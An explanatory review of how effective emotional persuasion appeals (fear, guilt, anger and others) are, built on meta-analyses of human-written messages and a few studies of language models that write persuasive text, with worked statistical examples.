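# Which emotional persuasion tactics language models produce and how well they work

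## Emotional appeals and how their effects are measured

An emotional appeal is a message, or part of one, meant to persuade people by making them feel a particular emotion. Charities, health departments and political campaigns have long used emotional appeals, and psychologists have tested them in experiments since the 1950s. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write them on request and sometimes include them without being asked.

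There are three separate questions about an emotional tactic: how often a model uses it, whether it changes what people think or do, and whether the emotion caused the change. A model may offer a lot of encouragement that has no effect, and a frightening leaflet may work because of a useful fact it contains rather than the fear. Most of the vocabulary for separating these questions, and nearly all of the measures, come from research on appeals written by humans.

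### Emotion in the text and emotion in the reader

Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, distinguish the emotion an author experienced, the emotion the author expressed in the text, the emotion a reader perceives there, and the emotion the reader then feels. They collected 7,200 social media posts from the people who wrote them, and asked other people to identify the emotion the author had expressed in each of 1,440 posts. Compared with the authors' own answers, individual readers had an average F1 score of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement. They did best on sadness, at 0.60, and worst on surprise, at 0.35. Readers agreed with one another more than with the authors, at 0.57, so readers can agree on an emotion and still misidentify what the author expressed.

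Persuasion also involves the emotion that a message is meant to arouse. This can differ from the emotion the message expresses (a furious speech may be meant to frighten its listeners) and from what the audience feels. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), a meta-analysis that statistically pools 248 studies, therefore distinguishes "depicted fear", a property of the message, from the fear that people experience. Only 71 of the studies measured the audience's fear.

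*Message Properties, Mediating States, and Manipulation Checks* (O'Keefe, 2003) gives a good argument for defining appeals by their content. If a strong fear appeal is defined as one that frightens people, campaign writers can learn from research on fear appeals only that they should write something frightening, not how to do it. Anyone who audits a language model's output has to work from content anyway, because a transcript doesn't record what readers felt.

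Suppose that a relief fund wants £10 from each reader for families whom a flood has driven from their homes. The request stays the same, and only the sentences before it change. (The details are invented.)

| Appeal | Text before the request |
|---|---|
| Fear | Standing water breeds disease, and the camp is two miles from your street. If nobody pays for the clean-up, your family could be next. |
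| Guilt | You slept in a dry bed last night. Four hundred families down the road did not, and you have known about them for a week. |
| Anger | Officials knew that the embankment was failing and spent the repair money on new offices. These families are paying for it. |
| Hope | After the last flood, gifts like yours had the school open again within a month. We can do it again. |
| Facts only | The flood displaced 400 families. £10 buys one family clean water for a week. |

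The fear version is a little strained because a fear appeal, in this literature, warns people of harm that will come to them if they ignore the advice, so a charity has to find some danger to the donor. Guilt needs a reader who has fallen short of a standard that the reader accepts, and anger needs a culprit. The hope and factual versions both contain an efficacy statement, which assures readers that the recommended action works or that they are able to do it. If hope raised more money than guilt, the explanation might therefore be either the feeling of hope or the information that donations reopen schools. The factual version can also evoke emotion, since some people will pity 400 homeless families without any prompting.

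O'Keefe distinguishes three claims: that people who feel more of an emotion are more persuaded, that one message persuades more than another, and that it does so because of the emotion it arouses. To support the third, researchers must compare the messages, measure the feeling, show that the message changed it, and show that the feeling in turn is associated with persuasion. O'Keefe found that studies of guilt appeals had often gathered all the necessary data but used the guilt ratings only to confirm that the message meant to arouse guilt did so. Even the full analysis leaves some doubt about whether the emotion caused the persuasion, because experimenters assign messages at random but not feelings, and people persuaded by the facts may report more guilt afterwards.

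### Attitudes, intentions and behaviour

An attitude is how favourably someone regards something, such as a relief fund. An intention is a plan to give to the fund, and the behaviour is giving. The studies that Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled measured attitudes by asking people whether they agreed with statements such as "I don't like speeding". They measured intentions by asking, for instance, whether people planned to find someone to teach them breast self-examination. Measures of behaviour ranged from self-reports of having sought help to medical records.

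Researchers disagree about how far one outcome can stand in for another. Tannenbaum and colleagues averaged all three outcomes into a single score, partly because they were consistent with one another (a reliability of 0.87, where 1 is perfect) in the studies that had measured all of them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found no such agreement. They had AI models talk with 14,779 British adults about real petitions and recorded how much people supported the petition and whether they signed it. The effects on support and signing correlated at 0.05 across 15 versions of the conversation, and at 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in a second experiment.

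Correlations over so few points are imprecise and, taken alone, would not rule out a moderate relationship. The comparison of prompts is stronger evidence. An instruction to persuade with information raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, against 0.07 for other prompts, yet signing rose by about the same amount under both (12 and 13 percentage points). Attitudes also shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. A message can therefore get sympathisers to act while changing hardly any minds.

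A simpler method is to ask people how convincing they find a message. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis of 40 results, reported a correlation of 0.41 between these ratings and attitudes, and its abstract recommends using the ratings to test campaign material. But this correlation is calculated across individual people, while a campaign needs to rank messages. Suppose three people rate message A at 5, 7 and 9, and it shifts their attitudes by 3, 5 and 7 points. Three others rate message B at 4, 6 and 8, and it shifts their attitudes by 4, 6 and 8 points. Ratings and shifts correlate at 0.83 across the six people, but message A has the higher average rating and message B has the larger average effect.

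People may also rate a message highly because they already agree with it. The National Communication Association gives the example of smokers who are trying to quit. AlphaGalileo's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* describes a study in which 1,524 political practitioners and 21,247 laypeople did little better than guessing when they predicted the effects of messages that researchers had tested on other people. A rating of "highly persuasive" from human raters or another language model is weak evidence that a text persuades.

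The usual theory of how readers process persuasive messages is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in the 1980s. People who are motivated and able to think about a message weigh its arguments, which is called the central route. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's apparent expertise. Emotion can work through either route. According to *Emotion and persuasion* (Petty and Briñol, 2015), a feeling can transfer directly to the proposal when people think little, and it can serve as an argument or bias their thoughts when they think hard. O'Keefe objects that the model's researchers define a strong argument as one that produces favourable thoughts under scrutiny, which doesn't explain how to write one. It is also hard to tell from a text which route its readers will take. A reader who skims a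 page of statistics and concludes that the writer must be an expert, for example, has taken the peripheral route. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026), an audit of five language models, nonetheless places the models' logic and evidence on the central route and humans' emotional appeals and testimony on the peripheral one.

### Effect sizes

Studies score their outcomes on different scales, so anyone who wants to compare them needs a common unit. The standardised effect d is the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation, which describes how widely individual scores spread around the average:

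d = (mean of persuaded group − mean of comparison group) / standard deviation

If people who read the guilt appeal rate the fund at 62 out of 100, people who read nothing rate it at 57, and the standard deviation is 25, then d = 5/25 = 0.20. If the scores are bell-shaped, about 58% of the guilt group would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. Many papers report Hedges' g, which is d with a small correction for small samples. Others report the plain difference, which here is 5 percentage points on the scale of 0 to 100.

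Some studies report a correlation, r, between the message people received and the outcome. For two groups of equal size, the conversion is

d = 2r / √(1 − r²)

so that r = 0.20 gives 0.40/0.98, or about 0.41. The arithmetic works for any correlation, including one between how guilty people felt and how much they gave. In that case, however, the resulting d does not describe the effect of a message, because no experimenter created the two groups that it appears to compare.

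For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use the odds ratio (OR). If 30% of one group donate and 20% of the other, the odds are 0.43 and 0.25, and the ratio is 1.71. The conversion takes its natural logarithm:

d = ln(OR) × √3/π

which here gives 0.54 × 0.55, or about 0.30. Tannenbaum and colleagues divide the logarithm by 1.81, which amounts to the same thing.

These conversions are approximations. *Converting Between r, d, and Odds Ratios*, a guide to the effectsize statistics package, gives an example in which a difference in salaries is d = −0.72 when computed directly and −0.67 when the salaries are first split into high and low and the odds ratio is converted. The starting level matters much more. A rise of 10 percentage points corresponds to a d of 0.22 if donations go from 45% to 55%, and of 1.05 if they go from 2% to 12%. Two results can therefore rank differently in percentage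 points than in d.

### What the persuaded group is compared with

The measured effect of an emotional appeal depends on what it is compared with. If 10% of people donate when they see no message, 18% after a factual version and 20% after a guilt version, the guilt appeal raises donations by 10 percentage points over no message and by 2 points over the factual version. The 10-point difference measures the effect of sending the guilt message at all, while the 2-point difference is closer to the contribution of guilt.

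Studies of fear appeals differ in what they compare a frightening message with. Tannenbaum and colleagues took the most frightening message in each study and compared it with no message where possible. If the study had no such group, they used a neutral message or, if there was none, a less frightening one. Their average effect of d = 0.29 therefore compares more depicted fear with less or none. The original reports often omitted the wording of the milder messages, so the coders could not always tell a neutral message from a slightly frightening one.

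Differences between groups tend to be smaller when both read a serious attempt at persuasion. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such choices, such as whether to stress gains or losses, and found small average differences.

Trials of AI persuasion commonly compare a persuasive conversation with an unrelated one. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the control group chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. This controls for the novelty of talking to a machine, but the measured effect still reflects everything else in the persuasive conversation, including the facts, the direct request, and several minutes of attention to a cause that people might never have heard of. In the second experiment, all eight strategies raised petition signing above the control group's level,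 by 16.2 to 23.7 percentage points. The choice of strategy could account for at most the 7.5-point gap between the best and the worst. A large effect from a model with an emotional prompt therefore doesn't show that emotion itself had a large effect, and it isn't comparable with the effect size (d) from a fear study, even after converting the units.

Another design compares the model's message with a human's. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pools studies of this kind. In these studies, a difference of zero means that the model and the human were equally persuasive, whether both persuaded very well or not at all.

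### Backfire, null results and reactance

An appeal backfires when it leaves people further from the goal than no message would. If 10% donate without any message and 7% donate after the guilt appeal, the appeal has backfired. If 15% donate after the guilt appeal and 18% after the factual one, guilt has worked less well than facts, but it has still raised donations above the 10% baseline. A result is null when the effect can't be distinguished from zero. An estimate of 1 point, give or take 4, is null, and the true effect could be a modest benefit or a modest harm.

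Disputes over fear appeals have often been about this distinction. One hypothesis is that a frightening message without an efficacy statement drives people away from the advice. A more cautious version is that the message only helps less, or doesn't help at all. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested the two separately, but they count any negative d as a backfire. If a study's only comparison group had read the milder message in the flood example, the stronger appeal would count as a backfire because 15% is lower than 18%, even though it raised donations compared with no message.

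The usual explanation for a true backfire is reactance, the anger and counter-arguing that arise when people sense that a message threatens their freedom to choose. A line such as "Only a heartless person would close this page" can provoke it. The anger in reactance is directed at the persuader, whereas a successful anger appeal directs it at a third party, such as the officials who neglected the embankment. A study may find no overall effect despite reactance if a guilt appeal moves some readers to give and annoys as many others into refusing. According to the persuasion knowledge model, a theory that Hölbling and colleagues summarise, merely recognising a message as an attempt to persuade can lead people to resist or reinterpret it.

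### How a tactic gets into a model's text

A language model may use an emotional tactic because of its training, because someone instructed it to persuade, or because of the subject the user raised. Poungpeth and colleagues found signs of each in 6,000 simulated conversations. Under the same minimal instructions, Alibaba's Qwen3 used positive emotional appeals considerably more than the five-model average, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards logic and evidence. The researchers attribute such differences to training, which is plausible, but they compared finished models, so they cannot tell which stage of training was responsible. Explicit instructions to be persuasive made the models use more logical argument and more framing (presenting a matter selectively), and invite reflection far less often. The use of encouragement also varied with the topic, appearing in 53.1% of the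 models' replies about mental health and 19.6% of their replies overall.

In most persuasion experiments, researchers choose the strategy and write it into the model's instructions. These experiments can measure how a tactic affects people, but not how often a model would use it unprompted.

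## What meta-analyses found about fear appeals

The evidence on frightening messages is plentiful and mostly old. Tannenbaum and colleagues gathered 127 articles, 9% of them unpublished. The articles report experiments from 1954 to 2015 on 27,372 people in 248 separate samples. University students made up 145 of the samples, and the average participant was 23. Most of the messages were about health. They warned of cancer, HIV or tooth decay and urged people to stop smoking, use condoms or floss.

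### The average effect

Depicting more fear, compared with less or none, had a pooled effect of d = 0.29 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.35), or about 7 points on a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25. The dissertation version of the study by Tannenbaum and colleagues gives separate averages of 0.23 for attitudes, 0.31 for intentions and 0.27 for behaviour. These similar averages suggest that fear changes what people do about as much as what they think, although only 70 samples measured behaviour, often by asking people what they had done.

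Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, called the effect small and warned against treating fear as a panacea, according to PsyPost's *Fear based appeals effective at changing attitudes and behaviors after all* (2015). She also said that a fear appeal "more than doubles the probability of change", but the pooled effect of d = 0.29 is too small for that. It corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.7, so if 20% of people would follow the advice after a mild message, about 30% would after a frightening one.

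Fear appeals frighten people much more than they persuade them. In the 71 samples that measured felt fear, the messages raised it by one standard deviation (d = 1.00). *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior* (Carey, McDermott and Sarma, 2013) pooled experiments on road safety messages and found a correlation of 0.64 between seeing the threat and feeling afraid (a d of about 1.7). Yet the 27 driving samples in the larger pool showed an average effect of only 0.11 on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, with an interval that includes zero.

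The effects also vary widely around the average. Sampling error accounts for only about 15% of the differences between results (I² = 85%). The standard deviation of the true effects is nearly 0.5, by a rough calculation from the published figures. If those effects follow a bell curve around the average of 0.29, roughly a quarter of them are below zero. Some of these come from conditions that the experimenters probably expected to fail, such as messages with weak arguments. Even so, the average is a poor predictor of any single message's effect.

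### What makes a fear appeal stronger

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested 16 hypotheses about when fear appeals work and found no support for most of them. Messages urging people to get a medical test did no better than messages urging prevention, and people who had already begun to change their habits responded much like people who hadn't. Effectiveness did vary with the content of the message, how often people had to act, and the share of women in the audience.

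| Feature of the message or advice | Average d | 95% interval | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 0.28 to 0.50 | 78 |
| Stresses susceptibility only | 0.43 | 0.08 to 0.79 | 20 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 0.13 to 0.33 | 125 |
| Stresses neither | 0.12 | −0.03 to 0.27 | 17 |
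| Asks for a one-time action | 0.43 | 0.30 to 0.56 | 82 |
| Asks for a repeated action | 0.21 | 0.14 to 0.29 | 166 |

Severity is how bad the harm would be, and a leaflet that says many women die of breast cancer stresses it. Susceptibility is how likely the harm is to happen to the reader, as when a leaflet says that one woman in fourteen will develop breast cancer and adds "You also run that risk!" In half of the samples, people saw messages that raised severity alone. These were less effective on average than messages that raised both severity and susceptibility, but the confidence intervals overlap slightly, so the difference isn't significant by the researchers' own test.

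Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended one-time actions, such as getting vaccinated, as when they recommended actions that people have to keep up, such as exercising. The expected d also rose by 0.03 for each additional 10 percentage points of women in a sample, so it would be about 0.3 higher for an all-female sample than for an all-male one. In the dissertation's separate analyses, this slope was statistically significant for intentions but not for attitudes or behaviour.

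Nobody assigned these features at random across the 248 samples, so experiments on vaccination may differ from experiments on exercise in the disease, the audience and the quality of the writing, as well as in how often people must act. The dissertation's main analysis used a fixed-effect model, which assumes that every study estimates the same true effect and gives large studies most of the weight. It found that fear worked better in collectivist cultures, and that mentioning death helped or hurt depending on whether the advice flattered the reader's self-esteem. Both findings disappeared in the journal article, which used a random-effects model that allows the true effect to vary. The random-effects results are more trustworthy because the I² of 85% suggests that the true effect did vary between studies. The differences for efficacy statements, one-time actions and women appeared under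 both methods.

### The extended parallel process model

The usual explanation for why efficacy statements help is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte set out in 1992. *Parallel* refers to the two ways people can respond to a threat, by dealing with the danger or with their own fear.

When the flood charity warns that disease from standing water could reach the reader's street, the reader first appraises the threat, judging how serious the disease is and whether it could spread that far. A reader who sees little danger loses interest, while a worried one goes on to appraise efficacy, which has two parts. Response efficacy is whether the recommended action works (would paying for the clean-up stop the disease?), and self-efficacy is whether the reader can carry it out (can I spare £10?).

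If both answers are reassuring, the reader turns to danger control and acts against the threat, here by donating. If they aren't, the reader turns to fear control and tries to feel better without removing the danger. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives the examples of avoiding the subject, playing down the risk and rejecting the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* describes drivers who decide that they themselves can text safely.

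The pooled data fit some of the model's predictions. Messages that stressed both severity and susceptibility were more effective than messages that stressed neither, and efficacy statements roughly doubled the effect. But messages without an efficacy statement still had an average effect of 0.21, which is evidence against the model's prediction that fear works only with high efficacy.

Defenders of the model reasonably reply that it concerns the efficacy readers perceive, which depends partly on what they already believe. Most people already know that a seat belt works and that they can fasten one, so a frightening film about car crashes may need no efficacy statement. To test the model properly, researchers would have to measure perceived efficacy and felt fear and check whether people who felt afraid and helpless turned to fear control, but few experiments did this.

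Some versions of the theory also hold that too much fear makes a message less persuasive. Tannenbaum and colleagues tested this in the 21 samples with at least three levels of depicted fear. The most frightening message and the moderate one had nearly the same effect (d = −0.05, interval −0.34 to 0.24). This suggests that extra fear stops helping beyond some point, though the interval is wide enough to include a meaningful gain or loss in persuasion. Studies that follow the same people as their fear rises and falls have found that persuasion peaks at a moderate level of fear, a pattern that comparisons between groups can miss.

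### Which kind of efficacy statement helps

Tannenbaum and colleagues grouped statements about response efficacy and self-efficacy together. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, separated the two. They pooled 158 comparisons with 19,736 participants, left out attitudes, and averaged intentions and behaviour together. The overall effect was similar, at 0.31.

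Messages that said the advice works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for messages that didn't. Telling readers that they were able to follow the advice (positive self-efficacy information) made no detectable difference, with an average effect of 0.29 with it and 0.31 without. This contradicts theorists who hold that a fear appeal needs both kinds of statement. But it is only weak evidence that self-efficacy information is useless, because 37 of the 44 comparisons that included it also said that the advice works. Only one experiment, by Sandy Wurtele and James Maddux in 1987, varied self-efficacy by itself and measured intentions or behaviour. It had about 40 people for each comparison.

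Bigsby and Albarracín then looked at 19 comparisons from experiments that had varied both the threat and the efficacy information. Among people who read the frightening message, those who also read positive efficacy information scored 0.79 standard deviations higher than those who did not. That is a very large effect for a sentence or two, and the wording of the weaker messages may explain some of it. In one HIV study, the positive version said that condoms prevent infection, and the negative version warned that people can catch HIV even while using one. In a bulimia study, the positive version said that asking for help would be easy, and the negative version said it would be hard. A real campaign would rarely argue against its own advice, so adding an efficacy statement to an ordinary frightening message probably has an effect smaller than 0.79.

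According to the theory, negative efficacy information should turn readers against the advice. Bigsby and Albarracín found no significant evidence of this, but only eight comparisons involved messages that told readers the action was both difficult and ineffective. They also suggest that nearly all the averages may have been positive because researchers wrote the frightening message more persuasively than the mild one. If so, some of the effect attributed to fear in every meta-analysis comes from better writing.

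### Whether fear backfires

Opponents of fear appeals argue that they make people defensive and work only in rare cases. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* cites a 2018 article by Gerjo Kok and colleagues as the most recent to revive this argument, and lists seven published responses to it.

The critics' best evidence comes from *Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), which analysed six experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. Threat changed behaviour when efficacy was high (d = 0.31) but had no reliable effect when efficacy was low. Efficacy information changed behaviour only when threat was high (d = 0.71). Peters and colleagues concluded that campaigners should use threats only after pilot studies have shown that their programme raises efficacy.

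Many of the samples behind the average of 0.43 may mix the effect of the fear with that of the efficacy statement. This design tests all four combinations, so it can separate the two effects, which the larger pools can't. The six studies suggest that neither threat nor efficacy is effective without the other.

Some results in the larger pool also support the critics. When a message stressed severity alone, the interval for its effect on behaviour ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so it may have had no effect. Messages that mentioned death and asked people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning, had an average effect of −0.11, with an interval from −0.41 to 0.18. In some individual experiments, the messages strongly backfired. In a 1977 study of dietary advice, people who received the frightening message followed the advice much less than the comparison group did (d = −0.99,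 and −1.23 after repeated exposure).

These findings don't show that fear generally backfires. Peters and colleagues report a null result for threat without efficacy, although Tannenbaum and colleagues cite their paper as finding negative effects. Six studies could easily miss a modest benefit. If their true effects vary as much as those in the larger pool, the standard error of their average is about 0.2, as large as the effect Tannenbaum and colleagues found for messages without an efficacy statement.

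The dissertation also counts the experiments in which the frightened group did significantly worse. There were nine among 154 samples without an efficacy statement (5.8%) and three among 94 with one (3.2%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. All nine failures without an efficacy statement stressed severity but not susceptibility and asked for a repeated action. That pattern is worth testing, but the researchers noticed it only afterwards, and many successful appeals had the same features.

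Fear appeals also had a positive average effect, 0.37, in the 33 samples on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, a field in which a backfire could lead to deaths. Bigsby and Albarracín list Allison Earl and Albarracín's 2007 meta-analysis of HIV-prevention programmes among those that found that fear appeals had a positive overall effect.

The opposing verdicts come largely from the rules for admitting studies:

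| Meta-analysis | Experiments admitted | Outcomes | Effect of fear without efficacy information | Effect of fear with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | Any that varied depicted fear (248 samples) | Attitudes, intentions, behaviour | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | Any that varied fear and described the message well enough to code (158 comparisons) | Intentions, behaviour | 0.18* | 0.35* |
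| Peters and colleagues | Only those that varied threat and efficacy independently (6 studies) | Behaviour | No reliable effect | 0.31 |

*\* Response efficacy only.*

A broad inclusion rule gives a precise average over experiments that differ in many ways besides the one of interest, while a strict rule gives a cleaner comparison but leaves too few studies to settle the question. All three teams found that fear appeals work better when the message also offers an effective way to avoid the threat. They disagree about whether fear appeals without that information have a small benefit or none, and the larger pools of studies make a small benefit more likely.

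Tannenbaum and colleagues also say that no identified circumstances make fear backfire. This holds for the categories they tested, in that no category's average effect was significantly below zero. But the effects varied so much that a category with a positive average could still include many harmful messages. Nobody has yet shown how to recognise those messages in advance.

### Missing studies and newer evidence

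If researchers leave disappointing results unpublished, the averages will be too high. Small studies need large effects to reach statistical significance, so a surplus of small studies with large effects is a sign of this bias. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no such surplus, with a correlation of −0.02 between a study's effect and its standard error.

Bigsby and Albarracín added a selection model, which estimates how likely studies with different p-values are to be published and corrects the average effect for this. One of the model's three versions showed signs of bias, but the corrected effect was 0.24 to 0.25, compared with 0.25 uncorrected, so publication bias seems unlikely to explain the whole effect. The two checks aren't independent, because Bigsby and Albarracín started from the earlier list of studies and reused more than half of it. Tests of this kind also can't detect the other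 problem they raised, that a study may compare a well-written frightening message with a poorly written mild one.

Interest in fear appeals has grown since the pandemic. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a systematic review that describes studies without pooling them, covers 54 articles, 42 of them published between 2020 and 2024. Fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one study measured whether people got vaccinated. It compared flipcharts about tetanus with and without a fear appeal and found no difference in uptake. This single null result doesn't outweigh the 70 behavioural samples in the older pool, but the newer studies provide very little evidence about behaviour.

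### What to expect from a frightening message written by a model

If a model's text affects readers as human text does, a frightening message should have an effect of about 0.4 with an efficacy statement and about 0.2 without one, compared with a milder message or none. If 20% of readers donate to the flood charity after a mild appeal, these averages predict that about 35% would donate after a frightening appeal that explains how the clean-up will stop the disease, and about 27% after one that only describes the danger. Peters and colleagues would expect donations after the appeal that only describes the danger to stay near 20%.

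In the pooled studies, written messages did at least as well as pictures and videos (0.36 against 0.20, with overlapping intervals), so a model that produces only text has no obvious disadvantage. Samples from the general public averaged 0.14, compared with 0.34 for university students. That difference isn't significant either, but it is a reason to expect less from a model's message outside the laboratory. A one-off gift should be easier to get than a monthly donation. The best-supported efficacy statements say that the action works ("£10 pays to drain the water before the disease spreads"), rather than how easy it is to give.

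The effect of a single message could still be much larger or smaller than these figures. To measure what fear contributes, researchers would have the model write four versions of the same appeal, frightening or mild, each with and without an efficacy statement, and randomly assign readers to them. They would need about 650 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting that an efficacy statement raises the effect of fear from 0.21 to 0.43. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled samples that averaged 110 people across all conditions.

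## What meta-analyses found about guilt, anger, regret and other emotions

Researchers have tested appeals to other emotions much less than appeals to fear. The main meta-analyses cover 26 studies of guilt appeals and 55 of anger, and the research on regret mostly measures how people expect to feel rather than the effect of a message. Several of these meta-analyses report the effect as a correlation, r, between the message and the outcome. At the small values typical of persuasion research, d is about twice r.

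### Guilt

Guilt moves people to make amends, according to *When guilt works* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2023). A guilt appeal therefore has to arouse guilt and then offer a way to relieve it. Shame concerns the kind of person someone is rather than something they did. The communication scientist Monique Turner found that people resist more when a message arouses shame, according to Scientific American's *Guilt-Tripping for the Public Good Often Achieves Its Intended Result*.

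More explicit guilt appeals arouse more guilt than less explicit ones but may persuade less. O'Keefe reported this in *Guilt and Social Influence* (2000), from five studies that compared the two. The more explicit appeals were less persuasive (r = −0.26, or a d of about −0.54). Because both groups read a guilt appeal, these studies don't show that guilt appeals reduce persuasion compared with no guilt appeal.

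Later estimates of the effect of guilt vary widely. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Guilt on Health-Related Attitudes and Intentions* (Xu and Guo, 2018) pooled eight studies with 2,061 people and found r = 0.49 (d = 1.12). *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Effect of Guilt on Compliance* (Boster and colleagues, 2016) pooled 47 results and found a correlation of 0.26 between experienced guilt and compliance with a request. Peng and colleagues found an effect of 0.19.

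| Meta-analysis | What it compares | Effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| *Guilt and Social Influence* | More explicit with less explicit guilt appeals (5 studies) | −0.54 |
| Boster and colleagues | People made to feel guilty with people who were not (47 results) | 0.54 |
| Xu and Guo | Guilt-based health messages (8 studies) | 1.12 |
| Peng and colleagues | Guilt appeals with neutral messages or tasks (26 studies) | 0.19 |

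Boster and colleagues did not measure guilt appeals. Many experiments in this tradition lead people to do something wrong and then ask them for a favour. People who have just wronged someone may agree for reasons besides guilt, and a charity sending a letter can't first get its readers to do something wrong. Xu and Guo's estimate is nearly four times the average effect of fear, but Peng and colleagues point out that several of the eight studies behind it varied things that weren't meant to arouse guilt, such as beliefs about what other people do.

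The meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues is the best guide to guilt appeals because it includes only experiments that set out to arouse guilt and had a neutral comparison group. It covers 7,512 people, and the average effect was 0.19 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.28). But that average combines seven outcomes, one of which is guilt itself (0.46). The effects on persuasion were 0.14 for attitudes, 0.29 for intentions and 0.16 for behaviour. Ten of the 26 studies asked people to recall or imagine a guilty episode instead of showing them a message, though the 15 that used messages had the same average effect.

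Appeals that blamed the reader for the victim's suffering had an average effect of 0.08, compared with 0.36 for appeals that only described the suffering. Peng and colleagues suggest that people may reject the blame, or may feel a more general guilt about being better off than others, even when no one accuses them. In the invented flood appeal, the fund would do better to describe the 400 families than to add "you have known about them for a week". In Washington State University's *Guilt not as persuasive if directly tied to personal responsibility*, Peng said that guilt "can be effective, but it will not generate some magic outcome."

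The finding about blame is less certain than the two averages suggest. Experimenters didn't assign blame at random across the 26 studies, and once Peng and colleagues adjusted for other features, the interval for the difference ran from −0.60 to 0.04, which includes zero. They also report that stressing the reader's control over the cause weakens an appeal, but the adjusted interval for that difference runs from −2.54 to 2.24, which is too wide to support a conclusion.

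Guilt appeals did worst when they offered no way to make amends. The average effect was −0.20 in the three studies of this kind and 0.22 in the other 23. This fits the theory and resembles the finding that frightening messages work better with an efficacy statement. However, three studies are too few to show that such appeals backfire, and the difference was not significant after adjustment. The effect of guilt appeals also may not last. It averaged 0.21 when researchers measured it immediately but was −0.03 in the only study that waited more than a week.

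Peng and colleagues concluded from several statistical tests that missing studies had not inflated their average. Their breakdown gives some reason to doubt this, since the four unpublished studies averaged 0.01 and the 22 published ones averaged 0.22. They also removed two very large results (1.87 and 2.21) before calculating the average. With those included, it would have been 0.24.

None of this shows that guilt itself persuades people. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (Turner and Rains, 2021), which also pooled 26 studies, found that more intense appeals aroused more guilt (r = 0.29, or d = 0.61), but the appeals that aroused the most guilt were not the most persuasive. There was also no sign that a middle level of guilt worked best. The appeals also made people angry (r = 0.24, or d = 0.49, in eight studies), which could cancel out some of the benefit of the guilt, or the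 appeals may persuade mainly by informing people that someone needs help. With so few studies, the analysis could also have missed a moderate relationship between guilt and persuasion.

### Anger

An anger appeal blames someone for a wrong, as the flood example blames the officials. Psychologists expect anger to prompt action more than other unpleasant emotions, because it prepares people to confront a threat rather than avoid it. Walter, Tukachinsky and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Meta-Analysis of Anger and Persuasion*, which pooled 55 studies with 6,805 people and compared people the experimenters had deliberately angered with people in a neutral condition.

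Attempts to make people angry raised felt anger by about 0.9 standard deviations (r = 0.42) in the 28 studies that measured it, almost as much as frightening messages raise fear. Yet anger had no detectable average effect on attitudes (d = −0.06) or intentions (d = 0.12). Its effect on behaviour was 0.30, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.58.

We can infer little about anger appeals from the result for behaviour, because 11 of the 13 studies were about negotiation. In such studies, people typically make concessions to an angry opponent. The opponent's anger is directed at the person they want to influence, not at a third party as in an anger appeal. Wang, He and colleagues (2023), in *The advantages and disadvantages of interpersonal anger*, found that anger between people increased concessions (g = 0.26) but reduced prosocial behaviour such as helping (g = −0.55). Donating to charity is prosocial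 behaviour, so fundraisers who relied on the negotiation studies could easily conclude wrongly that scolding donors would increase donations.

For attitudes, Walter and colleagues had enough varied results to look for the conditions that make anger help or hurt:

| Condition | Average effect on attitudes (d) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anger about the subject of the message | 0.06 | −0.14 to 0.26 |
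| Anger about something unrelated | −0.18 | −0.30 to −0.04 |
| Strong arguments | 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.30 |
| Weak arguments | −0.10 | −0.30 to 0.10 |
| Message says the action works | 0.14 | 0.02 to 0.26 |
| Message does not say so | −0.16 | −0.30 to −0.02 |

Two of these averages are significantly below zero, which didn't happen in any category of fear appeal that Tannenbaum and colleagues tested. Anger made attitudes less favorable when it came from something unrelated to the message, such as recalling an irritating experience beforehand, and when the message didn't say that the recommended action works. These two results may partly reflect the same experiments, because researchers who ask people to recall an old grievance are studying mood and have little reason to say in the message that the action works. The average of −0.16 is therefore only weak evidence that an ordinary anger appeal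 backfires without such a statement.

The effect of anger on attitudes also depended on how strong the anger was. Across 12 studies, the effect was slightly positive when experimenters raised anger by less than 0.4 standard deviations, but it declined and became negative with larger increases. The typical study raised anger by 0.64 standard deviations. Strong arguments outperformed weak ones at low and moderate levels of anger but not at high levels, so very angry people may stop weighing what they read. Each of those comparisons rests on five or six studies.

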